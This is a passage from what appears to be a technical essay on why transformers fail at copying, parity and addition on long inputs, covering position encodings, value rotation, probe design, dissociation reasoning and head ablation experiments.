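letters. That is 1,536 letters for six layers and 8-bit arithmetic, but 393,216 for 16-bit arithmetic. A model may lose count much earlier than this bound, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. It therefore can't by itself explain why a 16-bit model fails at 2,000 letters.

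The theorem also doesn't cover RoPE, and it assumes one particular order of addition. With exact arithmetic, a NoPE model could keep count, because the opening marker's share of attention would shrink slightly with each letter. The overruns in frontier models look like the loop in the proof but may have another cause.

### Storing position in the values

RoPE and ALiBi change how much attention each token gets, which doesn't help much within a run of identical letters. Attention returns a weighted average of the tokens' values, so if every value is the same vector $v$, the average is $v$ under any weights. Position can still affect the result, but only by changing how much weight the markers around the string get.

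Guo and colleagues used a method that puts position into the values themselves. It rotates each value according to its token's position, takes the weighted average, and then rotates the result according to the current token's position:

$$R_q^{\,t}\sum_{j\le t}\alpha_{t,j}\,R_q^{-j}v_j$$

Here $t$ is the current position, $\alpha_{t,j}$ is the attention weight on token $j$, and $R_q$ is a rotation by one $q$-th of a full turn. If all the attention is on a marker at position $a$, the result is $R_q^{\,t-a}v_a$. Its angle shows how far the current token is from the marker, like the hand of a clock with $q$ hours.

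One such clock repeats after $q$ tokens, but several together can distinguish many more positions. Guo and colleagues gave four attention heads the periods 5, 7, 11 and 13. Each head can record the remainder when the distance is divided by its period.

| Distance from marker | Divided by 5 | Divided by 7 | Divided by 11 | Divided by 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| 41 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
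| 5,045 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 1 |

The periods are different primes, so the four remainders together don't repeat until the distance has grown by their product:

$$5\times7\times11\times13=5005$$

In the construction, the first layer measures each source token's distance from the marker that opens the source, and each copied token's distance from the marker that opens the copy. After writing the 40th letter, the model moves each of the four clocks forward by one and looks for the source token with the same readings, which is the 41st. If the source has only 40 letters, the token at distance 41 is the end marker, and the model stops. The same lookup determines which letter to copy and when to stop, and repeated letters don't affect it.

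#### Accuracy near the training limit

To test whether training finds this solution, Guo and colleagues trained two-layer models with value rotation on strings of up to 2,000 letters. About 90% of the training strings consisted of runs of the same letter or one letter repeated throughout, and the rest were random. The comparison models had six layers and were twice as wide. The table gives the percentage of strings of about 1,990 letters that the models copied exactly and ended correctly, averaged over three training runs.

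| Position method | Random letters | Runs of about 100 | One letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 75.0 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| RoPE | 97.2 | 80.9 | 25.7 |
| ALiBi | 99.7 | 92.7 | 12.2 |
| Hard-ALiBi | 100.0 | 21.5 | 5.6 |
| Fixed sine-wave positions | 96.9 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Value rotation | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

A model with Hard-ALiBi, the best encoding for copying random letters in *Repeat After Me*, again copied random letters perfectly but failed on nearly four-fifths of the strings with long runs. This supports the view that a model can copy random text well by relying almost entirely on content.

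The ALiBi model's results show why termination needs its own test. The model copied 93% of the strings with long runs, which require it to track each run's length, but only 12% of the one-letter strings. Misplaced reads can't have caused the one-letter failures, so nearly all of them must be termination errors. A likely reason for the gap is that each change of letter gives the model a landmark, so it has to count only about 100 letters at a time, but in a one-letter string it has to count all 2,000.

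Results varied widely between training runs, especially for RoPE on one-letter strings, where the standard deviation was 37 percentage points. The rules for ending training may also have favoured value rotation. Models with value rotation trained until they had almost no error, and in the run that Guo and colleagues plotted, the loss hardly moved for the first 40,000 updates before it fell sharply. For the other models, training began to wind down if the loss stopped improving after update 50,000, so a model with a longer plateau might have stopped too early. RoPE might do better than the table shows under a different training procedure.

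#### The collapse just past 5,005 letters

The evidence for how the models with value rotation tracked position comes from strings longer than any in training, because the perfect scores don't show which method they used. At lengths of 2,008 to 5,000 letters, the models averaged 98.0% accuracy on random strings, 99.6% on strings with long runs, and 99.8% on one-letter strings. They had learned a rule that worked at up to 2.5 times the longest training length.

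The models still copied 95% of random strings at 5,000 letters, but only 0.35%, or 1 string in 288, at 5,008. On strings with long runs, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 25% over the same eight-letter increase, and to almost zero at greater lengths.

In a string of 5,008 letters, the first, second and third letters have the same four remainders as the 5,006th, 5,007th and 5,008th, respectively. A model that finds letters by their remainders can't tell the two letters in each pair apart. This affects only a few letters, but a single wrong letter spoils an exact copy.

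The collapse at this length is strong evidence that the models were using a position index, because the other explanations don't predict it. The training texts only went up to 2,000 letters, so unfamiliar length should have caused trouble much earlier. Spreading attention over more tokens should have caused a gradual decline. Content matching works about as well on 5,008 random letters as on 5,000. Training a model with other periods would test this further, by showing whether the collapse moves to their product.

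Strings of one repeated letter again help distinguish reading errors from stopping errors. At 5,008 letters, the three training runs copied 73%, 91% and 3% of these strings correctly, although accuracy collapsed on random strings in all three. A model that confuses the first letter with the 5,006th still outputs the right letter when both are `b`. But the end marker, at distance 5,009, has the same remainders as the fourth letter, so a model that confuses these two may stop after three letters or continue past the end.

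## What each combination of results supports

A failure at parity or addition can have different explanations depending on which probes the model passes. The table below combines results on the task with results on four of the probes described earlier, all at the task's input length. Random copying uses letters from a large alphabet, repeated-token copying uses the task's own tokens, such as bits, and an index query asks for the $k$-th token. A model passes if it does about as well as it does at its training lengths.

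| Task | Random copy | Repeated-token copy | Index query | Keyed retrieval | Supports | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | A fault outside simple lookup | Whether lookup also works during the task |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Broken position lookup, working content lookup | Whether the procedure works |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Losing the place or miscounting in repetitive text | Whether position lookup works many times in a row |
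| Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Trouble turning a number into a position | Whether the task requires this |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Trouble choosing among competing keys | Whether the task involves such a choice |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Errors that build up over a long output, or a termination error | Whether single reads are reliable enough for the task |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | A general problem with this length or with the instructions | Almost everything about the procedure |
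| Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | A method that does not need position lookup | Whether the method works on still longer inputs |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | No failure at this length | Which test fails first on longer inputs |

A model that passes all four probes but fails the task may still be failing at a lookup rather than at the procedure. The models that Whitecross and Rahimi tested often failed at a lookup after a calculation, even when they could do the same lookup if asked directly.

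If the model instead fails the two probes that depend on position and passes the others, broken position lookup is enough to explain its failure at running parity. The model would give wrong answers even with a perfect XOR. But it would also fail if it had never learned XOR, so both parts may be broken.

### Why passing one test and failing another is weak evidence

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they study brain damage. If a patient does badly at one task but normally at another, they call the difference a single dissociation. This does not show that the two tasks depend on different parts of the brain. As an analogy, Chater and Ganis (1991) point out in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* that many people can walk but can hardly run, although running uses the same parts of the body and just demands more of them.

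Copying and parity could be related in the same way. A model that puts 70% of its attention on the right bit might copy the bit correctly, but a later layer might not be able to combine it reliably with the running parity. The model would then pass the copying probe and fail at parity, even though the fault was in the lookup.

A double dissociation adds a case with the opposite pattern. In the standard example from *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, brain damage in Broca's area impairs speech production, while damage in Wernicke's area impairs comprehension. A difference in difficulty can't explain both cases, because damage should always impair the harder task more. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (Schmidt and Biafora, 2023) puts this in mathematical terms. If the same change in conditions improves one measure and worsens another, the two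 measures cannot both rise with a single underlying quantity.

A double dissociation between binary copying and running parity may be hard to find. A model that writes every running parity correctly must have used every input bit, so it should rarely be unable to fetch those bits for a copy. If it did fail at copying, the most likely reasons would be a termination error or too little training on copying.

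Even a double dissociation can wrongly suggest that two tasks rely on separate modules. Chater and Ganis examined a circuit of seven simple logic gates that stores one bit. It can either repeat a stream of `a`s and `b`s as they arrive or hold on to one letter and keep producing it, and it has no separate part for either task. When they damaged the circuit in many different ways, five kinds of damage stopped only the repeating, nine stopped only the holding, and sixteen stopped both.

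Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, likewise argue that a single process can mimic both kinds of dissociation. They recommend looking for a "reversed association", in which performance on two tasks improves together over some conditions but moves in opposite directions over others.

In Guo and colleagues' copying experiments, for example, switching from NoPE to RoPE raised accuracy on both random letters and long runs of letters. Switching from RoPE to Hard-ALiBi raised it slightly on random letters but lowered it sharply on runs. This suggests that copying the two kinds of text depends on at least two abilities, which fits the distinction between content lookup and position lookup. However, each encoding had only three training runs, so the slight gain on random letters could be due to chance.

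The same method would work for copying and parity. Researchers could train many models with different encodings and plot accuracy on one task against accuracy on the other at the same length. If a single lookup limits both tasks, the two accuracies should rise and fall together.

### What the probes demand besides lookup

A model can also fail a probe for reasons unrelated to lookup. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) borrows the idea of task demands from research on children. A child may know the answer but misunderstand the question or forget part of it.

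One study tested the same abilities in open language models using more and less demanding methods. For reasoning problems, the models either had to write an answer or only had to assign the correct answer a higher probability than the alternatives. For grammar, they either had to say which of two sentences was better or only had to assign the better sentence a higher probability. The less demanding method gave higher scores, and the difference was largest for models with fewer parameters or less training.

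A copying probe requires the model to interpret the request, produce the right format, recover from its own mistakes and stop at the right point. A researcher can remove most of these demands by giving the model the source and the first 29 bits of a correct copy, then comparing the probabilities it assigns to 0 and 1 for the 30th. Repeating this at every position measures how well the model finds each bit when all the earlier ones are correct. Guessing is right half the time, so the test needs many strings.

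Hu and Frank distinguish between making a test easier and making it a purer measure of an ability. Shortening the string to 20 bits makes copying easier, but the test then no longer covers the length at which parity fails. Comparing probabilities keeps the original length and removes demands that have little to do with lookup.

If a small model fails an index query and a large one passes, the large model may have better position lookup, or it may only understand the question better. A simple control is to ask the same question about a short string.

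### Supplying the right token

We can test whether the procedure works by doing the lookup for the model. I call this the companion test because it pairs with a copying probe. Directly before the model writes a running parity, we insert the correct input bit, and we correct the previous running parity if it was wrong. The model then only has to combine that bit with the previous parity.

| Copying the bits | Parity with the bits supplied | Most likely explanation |
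|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | Lookup is the main obstacle |
| Fails | Fails | Both lookup and procedure are broken, or the new layout confuses the model |
| Succeeds | Fails | The procedure is broken, or the new layout confuses the model |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Lookup works alone but fails during parity |

The interleaved format that Ebrahimi and colleagues used supplies the bits in this way. But they trained a separate model on each format, so their result shows that a model trained on the interleaved format can learn an XOR that works on longer strings, but not that the model that failed with the standard scratchpad had learned one.

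To test the failing model itself, the experimenter should include short examples of both layouts in its training, so that the layout with supplied bits is familiar. The experimenter should also sometimes supply a wrong bit. If the model is using the supplied bit, its answer should change.

Another way is to supply the token inside the model by patching, which means replacing part of its internal activity with activity from another run. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) identifies three heads in Llama 3 8B that would suit this. They matter for all four arithmetic operations, and each attends from the last token of the prompt to a single earlier token. Blocking the earlier attention that could have brought in information from elsewhere did not affect performance, so each head seems to fetch information only about the token it attends to.

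At a length where a model fails, a researcher could replace the output of an attention head that looks up digits with the output it would produce if it attended only to the right digit. If this corrected the answer, the failed lookup would be the cause of the error, and the rest of the model's procedure would work at that length. No one seems to have published such an experiment on parity or addition at lengths where a model fails.

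#### Removing the computation instead

The reverse approach is to leave the reads in place and simplify the computation. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) tried this using addition without carries. A model with relative positions learned the task easily from sums of up to five digits, and the paper concludes that carries are the main difficulty in addition. But removing the carries also removes a lookup, because the model no longer needs anything from the previous column. The result therefore shows that carries matter, but not whether the model has trouble finding them or using them.

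*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) adds difficulties one at a time to separate their effects. Its models train on two-digit sums. The first new test keeps the numbers in the same range but writes them in a three-digit layout. The next tests use three-digit numbers, first in sums without a carry into the hundreds, such as 241 + 320, and then in sums with one, such as 289 + 173. The last group also needs a new thousands digit, as in 782 + 289. If a model fails when only the layout changes, its errors on the later sums are not good evidence that it mishandles carries.

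#### Clues in the wrong answers

Wrong answers in addition can also help identify what failed, because a wrong digit has nine possible values, while a wrong bit has only one. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) finds that a large proportion of language models' addition mistakes fit one of two patterns. In a misalignment error, the model shifts the digits of one number by one or a few places. For example, a model that answers 72,896 for 53,726 + 1,917 has probably added 19,170 instead of 1,917. In a close carry error, the model carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10, as in 46 + 54 = 90.

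Misalignment suggests a lookup error, while a close carry error suggests a fault in the computation. The second inference is less certain because misreading a digit can also turn a 10 into a 9. Some models also wrote answers that were far too long, sometimes by thousands of digits. These are better explained as termination errors.

### How much of a failure can lookup explain?

Copying can fail a little or a lot, so it helps to estimate how much damage the same lookup errors would do to the task. Suppose a model copies $L$ digits with an exact-match accuracy of $c$. If its errors are independent, the accuracy of each read is

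$$p=c^{1/L}$$

If the task also has $L$ steps but needs $k$ reads at each, the highest accuracy it can reach with this lookup is

$$p^{kL}=c^k$$

Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. A model copies 40-digit strings with an exact-match accuracy of 67%, which implies that each read is 99% accurate. Adding two 40-digit numbers takes two reads per digit of the answer, or 80 in all (ignoring a possible 41st digit). Lookup errors alone would therefore limit addition to about

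$$0.67^2\approx 45\%$$

If the model's accuracy at addition is 45%, lookup explains the whole loss, and there is no need to assume a faulty procedure. If its accuracy is 5%, something else must be going wrong. The remaining accuracy per step is

$$\left(\frac{0.05}{0.45}\right)^{1/40}\approx 0.95$$

which means a further loss of about 5% at each step.

This estimate assumes that errors are independent, reads are equally hard in both tasks, and a misread always makes the answer wrong. It also depends on the number of reads. The table shows how the limit changes when we vary one assumption at a time.

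| Assumption | Highest accuracy at addition |
|---|---|
| Two independent reads per digit, each 99% accurate | 45% |
| Five reads per digit instead of two | 14% |
| Lookup fails completely on a third of the inputs and never on the rest | 67% |
| Reads are only 97% accurate during addition | 9% |

Five reads is realistic for some models, including the one-layer addition model that Cho and colleagues examined. If a model scores well above the limit we calculated, at least one assumption must be wrong.

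The result depends most on how hard the reads are. If reads were 96.3% accurate during addition instead of 99%, lookup errors would explain even an accuracy of 5%. This small gap could easily arise if the model copies by matching the preceding digits, which it can't do in addition.

Misreads that don't change the result have the opposite effect. If a column contains 7 and 9 and the model reads the 9 as an 8 when checking for a carry, it still gets the right carry. Two misreads in the same column can also cancel out. Real accuracy could therefore be higher than the calculated limit.

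With 100 test strings, a copying score of 67% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, so the limit for addition could be from about 34% to 58%. Researchers should also exclude termination errors from the copying score, because those errors don't measure the accuracy of individual reads.

The calculation is simpler for running parity because each step needs one distant bit and the last token written. If the model always reads the last token correctly, its accuracy at copying the bits is the upper limit on how often it can write a fully correct scratchpad.

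### Do the probe and the task use the same heads?

All these comparisons are more convincing if copying and the algorithmic task use the same attention heads to read the input. Researchers can check this by disabling (ablating) the heads that copying depends on and seeing whether accuracy on the task drops at lengths where the model normally succeeds. Disabling the same number of other heads would serve as a control.

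Veitsman and colleagues disabled attention heads to study forward and backward copying, and found that each direction depended on its own type of head. This double dissociation is easier to interpret than one based on test scores because the experimenters knew exactly what they had disabled. They did not test parity or addition.

*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) comes closer. It measured how much each head in Gemma 4 31B, a pretrained language model, contributes to several tasks that don't involve language. The same head had the largest effect on both copying and binary addition, with scores of 0.244 and 0.215. This head also tends to copy tokens in ordinary English text, so it may well do some of the reading in both tasks. The second most important head differed between the two. Associative recall, a form of keyed retrieval, depended most on yet another head, with a smaller effect of 0.097.

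If copying and parity depend on the same head, they don't necessarily share a lookup, because the head could be important for both without fetching any bits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found three heads in Llama 3.2 3B that were important for all six of its tasks. One was an attention sink, a head that puts most of its attention on a token that carries little information, such as the one that marks the start of the text.

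Two tasks can also share the heads that produce the answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that a symbolic task and a version in ordinary language used some of the same heads. The paper cautions that both tasks required a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might have been combining evidence or only preparing the answer. Binary copying and running parity both end in a 0 or a 1, so any heads they share are open to the same doubt.

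A more specific test would block the selected heads' attention only to the input bits. If this damaged both copying and parity, the heads would be reading the input in both tasks. To explain the failure on longer strings, researchers would also have to show that the heads start reading the wrong bits at the same length in both tasks, and that patching in the right bit corrects the output.

The answer may differ between models. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy exact tokens from heads that copy meanings, as in translation. Disabling the token-copying heads left performance on synonyms unaffected in Llama 2 7B, but harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms in Pythia. The paper suggests that the two kinds of head may be less separate in Pythia because it had much less training.

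### Can one model's copying explain another model's addition?

Models trained separately on copying and addition may learn different position lookups, so training one model on both tasks is a better test. If the model is trained to copy long inputs but to add only short ones, we can see whether the lookup it learned for long copying also works for long additions.

Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, ran the closest experiment to this. They trained small RoPE transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits, with digits written from the units upwards. Models trained only on addition did badly on longer numbers. Models also trained on a related task with numbers of up to 32 digits did much better. Subtraction helped, and so did a pair of tasks that split addition into adding each column without carrying and marking where the carries occur.

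In a control task, the model saw the same kind of sum but had to copy the first number. Training on longer examples of this task did not help the small models or SmolLM-360M, a pretrained language model, add longer numbers. SmolLM could copy numbers well beyond its training lengths and still fail to add them.

This is good evidence that learning to copy long inputs is not enough for addition. But it doesn't show that the models had the lookup that addition needs, because the control task only requires copying the first number. With $n$ digits in each number, the digit to read from the first number is always $2n+1$ places back, and the digit from the second is $n$ places back, so copying the first gives no practice at fetching digits from the second. The model can also copy by matching the digits it has just written, which doesn't help with addition.

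A better control would train the model to copy the first number in some examples and the second in others, using digits that often repeat. If addition then worked on longer numbers, the earlier failure was probably in lookup. If addition still failed, the difficulty would more likely be in using the two lookups together or in handling carries.

Cai and colleagues extended addition best when they trained on both column sums without carries and carry marking. When they used only one, column sums helped more. Carry marking also requires reading both numbers, so it should have helped about as much as column sums if reading the digits were the only obstacle.

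The same study found that practice at retrieving the character after a repeated string helped models copy longer strings, while practice at reversing strings did not. This fits the view that copying relies on content lookup. Cai and colleagues also disabled heads one at a time and compared which ones mattered for each task. Over the course of training, the more similar the heads that addition and subtraction depended on, the better addition tended to work on long numbers. They found no such relationship for the heads that addition and copying depended on. These are correlations, so they don't prove that sharing heads caused the improvement.

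Results also varied a lot between training runs, even with the same data, and accuracy on longer sums rose and fell during training. So comparing one copying model with one addition model gives only weak evidence. Training many of each and comparing the range of lengths at which they fail would give stronger evidence.

Running parity would allow a cleaner joint-training experiment than addition, because copying the bits requires exactly the same distant reads. A researcher could train one model to copy up to 40 bits and compute running parity for up to 20. The training data would include repetitive strings, so that matching the preceding bits would not be enough to find the next one. If the model could then compute parity at 40 bits, the earlier parity failure was probably due to lookup. If it could copy 40 bits but not compute their parity, the companion test could show whether it still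 had a working XOR at that length.
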